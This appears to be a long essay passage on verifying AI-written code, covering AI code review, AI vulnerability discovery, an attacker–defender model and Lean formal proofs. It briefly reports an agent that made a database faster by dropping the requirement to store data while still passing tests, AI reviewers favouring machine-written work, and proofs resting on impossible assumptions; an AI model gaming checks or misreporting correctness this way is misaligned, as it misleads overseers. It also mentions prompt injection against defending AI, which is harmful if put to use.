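Some companies merge changes unread as a matter of policy. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them with no person involved. Spotify began doing this before coding agents existed, for jobs such as updating the same component in thousands of programs. Automated tests suit such work because the changes are alike and the software should behave the same afterwards, whereas a new feature has no earlier behaviour to compare with.

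InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that as AI raised Spotify's output further, the company worked on testing, monitoring its running software and undoing bad changes quickly. The last two mainly reduce *c*, the harm from an escaped defect. If a fault that used to affect customers for five hours now affects them for one, a company can let several times as many such faults through for the same total harm. But undoing a change doesn't help when the fault has already leaked somebody's data.

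### Willison stops reading every line

Even careful programmers have begun to review less of the code their agents write. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, admits he no longer reviews every line, "even for my production level stuff". He had long distinguished firmly between vibe coding and professional work with agents, and calls the blurring of that distinction "quite upsetting". Willison (2025) had already begun to suspect that knowing when not to read code closely was a key skill, and found the idea deeply uncomfortable.

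His example is a small piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. He is confident that Claude Code will get this right, with tests and documentation. Veracode's October 2026 results suggest some caution, since models wrote unsafe code for about one in six of its SQL injection tasks, though that average covers many models besides the one he uses.

Willison compares his agents to another team in a large company. An engineer who needs that team's image-resizing service reads the documentation and starts using it, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. Willison acknowledges that a team, unlike Claude Code, has a reputation to protect and can answer for its mistakes. The other team's engineers have presumably also read their own code.

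He also worries about the "normalization of deviance", a term from studies of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People skip a precaution, nothing bad happens, and skipping it starts to seem normal. A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one change out of 200 still has a 61% chance of making 100 in a row without one. A team that trusted it because of that record and merged 120 changes a day would let in about three serious mistakes every five days.

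However, Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, and that what matters is being able to confirm that the agent did what it was told. He also trusts software more if somebody has used it every day for two weeks, because an agent can now produce impressive tests and documentation in half an hour. Daily use reveals ordinary faults well, but it would not reveal the flaw in the balance page, because honest customers rarely type stray quotation marks.

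Willison still thinks there are limits. The security company StrongDM adopted a rule that nobody writes or reads code. He called this "wildly irresponsible", although he wanted to know how it could be working.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

If people can't read all the code, AI might read it for them. In Faros's data, the share of pull requests that AI agents review rose from zero in the 2025 report to 25% in the 2026 report.

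The best AI reviewers find about a third of known defects, according to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). This benchmark contains 584 cases from real projects, 174 of them verified, and measures both how many of the defects a reviewer finds and how many of its comments are useful. The two scores can differ greatly. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, but 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would overrate it.

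There is no human score to compare with the one-third. The cases come from SWE-Bench, a collection of problems that people reported in popular open-source projects, so human reviewers had presumably let these defects through. If so, a system that finds a third of them would catch many faults that people miss. However, the models may have seen the projects' later fixes during training, which would inflate their scores. In the other direction, two of the three systems tested couldn't run the code, which a modern agent normally can.

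A reviewer can find more defects by flagging more problems, but it may also raise more false alarms. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench*, the earlier version of the benchmark, that agents told to look for every hidden problem also raised many spurious ones. In an extreme case, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of computer chip designs rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. These designs were at most 134 lines long, and the reviewer had to judge only a single component. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that several older models also often rejected correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse.

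Review tools do worse when a problem becomes clear only through discussion. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing tools over several rounds of comments and revisions and found that they consistently caught few of the defects.

The team with 120 changes a day has 12 defects a day, and 7.7 of them escape when people spend 25 minutes reviewing each change. Suppose an AI reviewer first finds a third of the defects, raises no false alarms, and has the author fix what it finds. People then miss 65% of the remaining eight, so 5.2 escape. The number escaping would barely fall if the AI found only defects that people would have noticed anyway. To bring it back to the original 1.75, the AI would have to find 77% of the defects, more than twice the share that the best systems found on CR-Bench-v2.

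A reviewer that rarely misses a defect but rejects a lot of good code could help about as much. If it flags 95% of the changes with defects and 40% of the sound ones, it flags about 55 of the 120 changes. People can then spend 55 minutes on each of those and merge the rest unread. Five defects a day escape. But 43 of the 55 warnings are false, and after a few weeks people may stop taking them seriously.

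An AI reviewer may also increase the amount of work, which these sums leave out. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who used GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, available since February 2025, with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more comments on each.

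Human contributors sent more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but later sent fewer than the comparison group. Automated accounts kept sending more. Human pull requests merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, while automated ones merged more slowly. This speed advantage shrank for larger changes, which is a concern because AI is making changes larger.

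Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and didn't use language models. The study measured speed and workload, so it doesn't show whether fewer defects escaped.

### AI checking AI

An AI reviewer may judge AI-written code too favorably. Xu and colleagues cite research on hiring in which language models consistently preferred machine-written résumés to human-written ones. A model with a similar preference in code review would be a poor judge of its own pull requests. Using a model from another company to review the code should help, though different models share some blind spots.

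Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help either, because they can all agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single test on the running software showed that the flaw didn't exist. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looks at the plain-language files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. AI reviewers caught less than 4% of the problems that human reviewers had pointed out, and in one case praised the passage that was wrong.

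These failures suggest requiring AI reviewers to demonstrate a defect before anyone spends time on it. The security auditors at SRLabs recommend this in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, and would accept a failing test, a short program that triggers the fault, or an argument showing how an attacker's input could reach it. A false alarm then uses computing time instead of a reviewer's attention. The rule is less useful for faults that are hard to demonstrate, such as a design that will be difficult to change next year.

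### From useless bug reports to sound ones

Besides reviewing changes, AI can search whole programs for flaws that everybody missed. Its ability to do this improved quickly in 2026.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program included in many other products, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities in it. By the time he ended the payments in January 2026, AI-written submissions had driven the share of valid reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*. At that rate, the maintainers had to investigate more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw.

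anderegg.ca's *AI and software security* (2026) recounts that within three months, by early April, Stenberg was seeing far fewer worthless reports and a "tsunami" of reasonable ones. It links the change to stronger models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Linux kernel's developers noticed the same shift. Some of the flaws that AI found were almost ten years old.

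In January 2026, OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, received fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years. People had written those flaws, and human reviewers had missed them, including the many who examined OpenSSL after 2014.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at combining several small flaws into one effective attack. The company gave it to selected organisations instead of the public, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Some people dismissed this as marketing. According to anderegg.ca, it was partly marketing, but Anthropic's technical report on the model showed real improvements across the board.

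The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. SRLabs makes this point about an earlier Anthropic project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found, and Anthropic validated, more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. When Joe Malcolm checked the three published examples in February 2026, none seemed to have a CVE, and the fixes for two had not appeared in any release. SRLabs also describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a smart card library, that was justified partly on the grounds that the old code kept triggering warnings from automated tools. Maintainers may change code to stop such warnings, whether or not the change makes users safer.

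Review time is therefore now short for old code as well as new changes. Valid reports take longer to handle than false ones because somebody has to write, test and release a fix for each. Mozilla can assign people to this, but many small projects that other software depends on have only one or two volunteers.

### The race for the remaining flaws

Defenders can use AI to remove flaws from old software and check new code before release, but attackers can use it to find the remaining flaws sooner. Attackers can also have agents read every fix an open-source project publishes, then attack users who haven't installed it yet.

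A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose attackers discover a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *b*, both at random, and that after defenders find it, the repair takes *L* years to reach users. Defenders find the flaw first with probability b / (a + b). They must then also hope that attackers don't find it while the repair is on its way, which has probability exp(−a × L). So:

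**chance that attackers can use the flaw = 1 − [b / (a + b)] × exp(−a × L)**

| | *a* | *b* | *L* | Chance that attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 months | 22% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 4 | 3 months | 5% |
| Both search ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 38% |
| Both search and repair ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 9 days | 22% |

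The second row represents what Project Glasswing tried to achieve, a period in which only defenders have the best tools. In the third row everyone has them, and the danger is greater than at the start even though defenders still search four times as fast as attackers. This is because a repair takes three months, and faster attackers have more chances to attack in that time. If a successful attack costs $100,000, the average cost of an escaped flaw rises from $22,000 to $38,000.

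That is a rise in *c*, and it applies equally to flaws in human-written and AI-written code. Attackers who learn of a flaw from its repair would make the delay even more dangerous, but the model leaves them out. It also leaves out flaws that defenders remove before release, which attackers never get a chance to exploit.

### Schneier on "instant software"

The security technologist Bruce Schneier considers where this may lead in his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. "Instant software" is his term for programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation, who may delete them soon afterwards. He deliberately takes an optimistic view of AI's progress and asks who would benefit.

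He thinks instant software is vulnerable in a different way from commercial products. AI-written programs were generally full of flaws when he wrote, which he blamed on both the models and users who don't understand security. But attackers usually can't get a private program's code, and a flaw in a program that lasts a day has little time to do harm. These advantages disappear if people keep the program running for years or upload it to a shared library. He also expects instant software to make code more diverse, which would force attackers to work harder for each target. That depends on models not repeating mistakes across programs, and there is evidence that they do repeat them.

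Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in new software, because AI tools that find and repair flaws could become a normal part of writing it. The easily found vulnerabilities would disappear first, leaving subtle ones that are expensive to find and therefore more valuable to criminals and intelligence agencies. In his most hopeful scenario, AI agents continuously scan networks and repair the flaws they find. Customers would then need the legal right to change software they had bought, a right they often lack under current licences.

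He lists several unknowns. It is unclear whether models will become good at finding flaws in commercial programs without the source code, though he expects that they soon will. They may learn to write secure code, but he is less sure that they will repair flaws as well as they find them, since a repair can break something else. Large organisations therefore test updates before installing them, which keeps *L* long. It is also unclear how many subtle flaws exist, and how well attackers and defenders will share what they find. Finally, attackers may be able to corrupt the defending AI itself, for example by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and he suspects that this problem may never have a complete solution.

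Schneier is most worried about old software. Internet-connected cameras, cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment often run poor code that no security team maintains, and some of these devices can't accept updates. If defenders can find flaws in such systems but not repair them, attackers will concentrate on them, and the best remaining defence may be AI that monitors incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the device. People wrote most of this code before language models could, so a rule requiring stronger safeguards only for AI-written code would not cover it.

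## What machine-checked proof adds and what it misses

Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee than review or testing can give. It produces a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a computer checks each step. De Moura wants AI to supply such proofs along with the code it writes.

### A proof about one small function

Heartbleed happened because OpenSSL didn't compare the length a visitor stated with the length the server had received. The following function, in the language Lean, makes that comparison and calculates how many bytes of the message to send back. It ignores the header and padding.

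```
def bytesToCopy (stated received : Nat) : Nat :=
  if stated ≤ received then stated else 0
```

`Nat` means a whole number that is zero or more. If the visitor states 5 and the server received 5, the function returns 5. If the visitor states 64,000 instead, it returns 0 and the server sends nothing.

The specification is a separate statement, called a theorem. This one states that the result never exceeds the number of bytes received. The proof comes after the word `by`.

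```
theorem never_too_many (stated received : Nat) :
    bytesToCopy stated received ≤ received := by
  unfold bytesToCopy
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.zero_le received
```

The `unfold` step replaces the function's name with its code, and `split` separates the two branches of the `if`. In the first branch, the stated length is no greater than the received length, as the theorem requires. In the second, the result is 0, which is never greater than a whole number. Together the branches cover every pair of numbers, which no set of tests could do.

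If the programmer forgot the comparison and returned `stated`, the proof would have to show that any stated length is at most any received length. That is false for a stated length of 64,000 and a received length of 5, so Lean would reject every attempted proof. Seggelmann, who wrote the flawed code, knew the requirement, so he could have stated this theorem. Proof works best against mistakes like his, where the requirement is clear and the code doesn't meet it.

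The theorem is weak, though. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, and the server would never answer a heartbeat. A second theorem could require the function to return the stated length whenever that length is acceptable. The standard also requires the server to discard overlong requests, but a function that answered them with everything the server had received would satisfy both theorems. A third theorem could rule that out, but the specification would then be longer than the code, and proof saves people the most reading when the specification is much shorter.

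Lean reduces each proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that such a kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for experts to examine completely, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

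Kernels can have bugs too, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's had one that affected its soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreements between them can expose a mistake in any of them. Xena also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. A simple check is to search for the word `sorry`, which makes Lean provisionally accept a statement without a proof.

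### An AI-written compression library

Many programs use the zlib library to compress data. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed the original library's tests. It then stated and proved theorems about that version, and began a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged pull requests between 19 February and 22 April.

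The main theorem is that if the library compresses any data smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes), at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original. Testing could never establish this, because there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes. The size limit comes from Claude's method of proof, not from the compression format. The method needed some limit, and Claude chose one that was large enough. A later theorem about the core algorithm lets the caller set the limit.

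Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the main theorem, so it doesn't show that the code compresses anything. It also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files, and the evidence for that comes from ordinary tests. The theorem doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor didn't produce, which is what an attacker would send.

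A proof of correctness doesn't establish how fast code runs, so speed has to be measured separately. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports a July 2026 benchmark in which the Lean library compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. Other libraries were faster, and the Lean one used more memory. AI agents made most of the improvements, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests, but a theorem requiring it to return whatever it had stored would have blocked the change.

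### Bugs outside the proofs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the new library. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proofs, then told it to look for flaws. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, tools that try huge numbers of generated inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code.

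They did find a fault in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code used the size written in the file without checking it. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The computer kept this sum in 64 bits, so any total of 2^64 or more started again from zero. If *n* was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. An attacker could trigger this with another 156-byte ZIP file, and the fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

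The proofs held wherever they applied, a strong result for a kind of software with a long history of memory flaws. Researchers saw the same pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found no bugs in the optimization steps that the proof covered, but some in the front end, which it didn't cover. A project with proofs therefore still needs fuzzing, especially for the unproven parts.

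### Proofs for existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied AI-written proofs to far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries that Google already fuzzes. Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs met them.

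The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

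Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Some had gone unnoticed for years, so people probably wrote most of them. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the program or the proof. A requirement to prove certain properties can therefore apply to all code without anyone having to find out who wrote it.

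The specification here is modest. The flawed balance page described earlier could satisfy a no-crash theorem, because it would return everybody's balance and then exit normally. The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers use other kinds, which run different machine instructions. But OpenNET reports a stronger result for the Linux kernel's own version of zlib, which Claude proved correct against the published standard for the format. The round-trip theorem had left conformance to the format to tests.

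### What a proof costs and what it saves

The traditional example of how much work a proof can take is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them.

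In the terms used earlier, a proof is worth its cost when, for each thousand lines,

**proof cost + specification cost < d × e × c × s**

where *s* is the share of the harm from escaped defects that the proof would prevent. Suppose a day of expert work costs $600, so that proof at seL4's rate costs $300 a line. Suppose also that each thousand lines contain five defects, that 10% escape, and that proof would prevent 60% of the harm. Leaving aside the cost of the specification, the sums are:

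| Harm from each escaped defect | Expected harm per thousand lines | Harm prevented by proof | Proof cost at seL4's rate | Fall in cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $300 | $300,000 | 1,000-fold |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10-fold |
| $10 million | $5 million | $3 million | $300,000 | None |

Proof was therefore already worthwhile for a few very critical programs. Even for those programs, the people who could have paid for it often didn't bear the harm from bugs. De Moura estimates that repairing Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenSSL usually received $2,000 a year in donations, which would have paid to prove about seven lines of code correct.

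AI has reduced the cost of some proofs by much more than a factor of ten. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean program that decompresses Zstandard files. The program has to build a table, and the format's specification gives three sample results to check it against. Several language models instead proved that four properties of the table hold for every valid input, including that it has the right size. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the table code to make the proof easier, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard decoder.

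Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. At that rate, matching the length of the seL4 proof would take about four hours. Writing a lot of proof is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2009, although lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent and software, unlike a theorem, keeps changing.

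The trading firm Jane Street had no interest in formal methods for 25 years because of their cost, but it is now building a team to work on them. It expects proofs to reduce the time people spend checking agents' code and to give agents better feedback as they work. In mid-2026, however, its engineers found that models still needed human guidance with complex proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) calls machine verification essential to productivity at AI's speed. It describes one specialist working with many AI agents and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

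Even when proofs are cheap, the specification still costs money. Suppose the proof is free, but an expert needs two days, at a total cost of $1,200, to write and review the specification for a thousand lines of code. That is worth paying where the proof prevents $30,000 of harm, but not where it prevents $300. In the $300 case, even if the proof also replaced five hours of human review at $75 an hour, the total saving would be $675, which is less than the specification costs.

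Proof saves more if agents keep rewriting the code while the specification stays the same, as they did with the compression library. Each new version brings the same risk of defects and would need another review, so the proof saves another $675 each time. By the second version, the total saving is $1,350, which covers the cost of the specification. Growth in output therefore makes proof more attractive when agents write more versions of the same component, but not necessarily when they write more programs that each need their own specification.

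### When the specification is wrong

The encryption library libcrux shows how much a claim of verification can leave out. Its maker, Cryspen, advertised it as formally verified and said it offered "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then examined libcrux and a related library. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in them, referring to Cryspen as CE Labs.

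Nine of the bugs were in code that the proofs didn't cover. One made the code handle byte order differently on different systems, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make the library reuse a number that encryption must use only once.

Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that libcrux was still in pre-release. Symbolic Software disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Kobeissi's paper says the other four vulnerabilities are in the specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the library stores data.

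The fourth was a false axiom. Axioms are statements that the checker accepts without proof, and libcrux used them to describe what certain processor instructions do. Symbolic Software (2026) found that the description of one multiplication was wrong, which undermined the proofs that relied on it. Given the axiom that 2 × 3 = 5, a checker will accept a logically valid proof that two boxes of three eggs hold five eggs.

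Symbolic Software has a commercial interest here, since it released a rival to one of the libraries in May 2026. But Cryspen fixed two of the reported flaws in March and credited the person who found them. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption code. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented which parts had proofs and in whether they reran the proofs when the code changed. Customers can ask about both practices without understanding the mathematics.

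AI-written software can fail in the same way. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proof. One component of their code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method, had a defect because its specification didn't match the published standard. The project relied on official sample results, trials with other software and human review of the specifications to catch what the proofs missed. The paper proposes that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that proof tools can read, so that each project doesn't have to translate the text.

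De Moura suggests a different way to get a trustworthy specification. An engineer and an AI first write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same answer. This works well for sorting a list or compressing a file, where the simple version is easy to understand. It helps less when the hard part is deciding what the program should do.

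### Specifications written by AI

If writing specifications now takes the most effort, AI could write them too. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software kits in formal languages and check it. A few short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows the code is correct. Claude had written the formal description of the code, the specification and the proof, and a checker can confirm only that the proof is valid for that description and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which does this kind of work for clients.

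In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the description in the original research paper on the method. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

| What AI wrote | Passed the automatic check | Matched the intended meaning or real code |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of real systems, by several leading models | Nearly 100% (syntax) | About 46% |
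| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, by one agent | 89.5% | 60.5% |

If every faithful statement in the second row also passed the check, about a third of the statements that passed had the wrong meaning. The figures measure how well AI writes descriptions and statements, not how often it can prove a program correct when given a good specification.

A false claim can pass a proof checker if its formal version assumes something impossible. Researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The system translated the step into Lean but required x to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal 5, so the statement covered no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Similarly, an AI could "prove" that a payment program never loses money by assuming conditions that no real payment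 satisfies.

Using another model to review the specifications helps only partly. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Somebody who understands the software therefore still has to read the specification. If the specification is short, this is less work than reading all the code, but the problem of careless review remains if that person approves it without reading it carefully.

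### Software that nobody has specified

It is fairly clear what an operating system kernel or a compression library should do. But a chat app or an online shop has hundreds of features, depends on outside services and changes every week, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as correct behaviour. Even for a simple queue that several parts of a program share, people must make many decisions before they can prove anything. Tolmach and Klaus ask, for example, whether items must leave in the order they arrived and whether the program can run out of memory.

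Teams can specify a few important rules without describing the whole program. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) tried this with an inventory system in which stock must never fall below zero. Lorica suggests that a payment system could have rules against losing money in a transfer or charging twice for one transaction. For the balance page, a rule that no request ever returns another customer's balance would cover both the SQL injection and the missing permission check.

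A proof can only check a rule that somebody has thought to specify. A user who doesn't think to ask for a permission check, as probably happened with many of Deng and colleagues' vibe-coded applications, is unlikely to ask for a proof that the check works. So the people whose software most needs proof get the least help from it, unless their tools supply the rules automatically.

Programming languages can supply some specifications through their type systems. A type system is a set of rules about what kind of data each part of a program may handle, and the compiler enforces it everywhere. Jane Street points out that types can rule out cross-site scripting entirely, such as by treating a visitor's text and a page's own code as different kinds of data. AI models still fail most of Veracode's tests for this flaw. A language that rejected the unsafe code would protect every program written in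 it from this flaw, without a separate specification for each.

### Differences between the proof and the running system

A shop can break Eisele's rule even after someone proves that the function for selling an item never takes stock below zero. The proof covers one order at a time, but the real system handles many at once. Suppose one item is left and two customers order it at the same moment. Both requests read a stock of 1, so both sales are allowed, and each subtracts 1, leaving −1.

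In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He argues that the gaps between them are a serious difficulty for every formal method. A proof usually connects the specification to the implementation. A missing rule about permissions is a gap between the properties and the specification, and the memory bug in Lean's runtime is a gap between the implementation and reality.

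His talk is mainly about proposals to prove that AI systems are safe in the physical world. One would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is harmless to people, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software. Ordinary programs are easier to verify because engineers designed the computers they run on and can describe those computers far more precisely than a human cell.

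Machine-checked proof may even suit some AI software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with funding from the UK research agency ARIA, whose call for proposals argued that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The paper describes the software that runs a language model as a promising target for proof, because mathematics defines exactly how the model should calculate its next word. A proof could show that a fast version follows that definition, but not that the model's answers are true or safe. A warning from Hatfield-Dodds about rounding also applies here. Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so a proof that treats those numbers as exact may not apply to the real program.

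Translation can open another gap. Many proof tools can't read a program's original language, so another tool translates the code first, and the proof applies to the translation. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticizes gaps in the tool that does this for libcrux. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating by fixed rules, ideally with a proof that the rules preserve meaning, because correcting one rule then fixes every program that relied on it. When a language model translates, each mistake may be different. Running both versions on the same generated inputs catches some of the errors with little effort. Anthropic's October proofs start from the machine instructions, which avoids translation from the source code and any faults in the compiler.

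Other properties need their own theorems. An encryption program can return the right answer every time and still leak its secret key if its running time varies slightly with the key and an attacker can measure the difference. De Moura notes that a proof can rule out such leaks, but only if it describes timing and memory use as well as results. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that formal verification will secure large parts of vulnerable systems but not remove every risk. Engineers still have to test the finished system on the machines where it will run.
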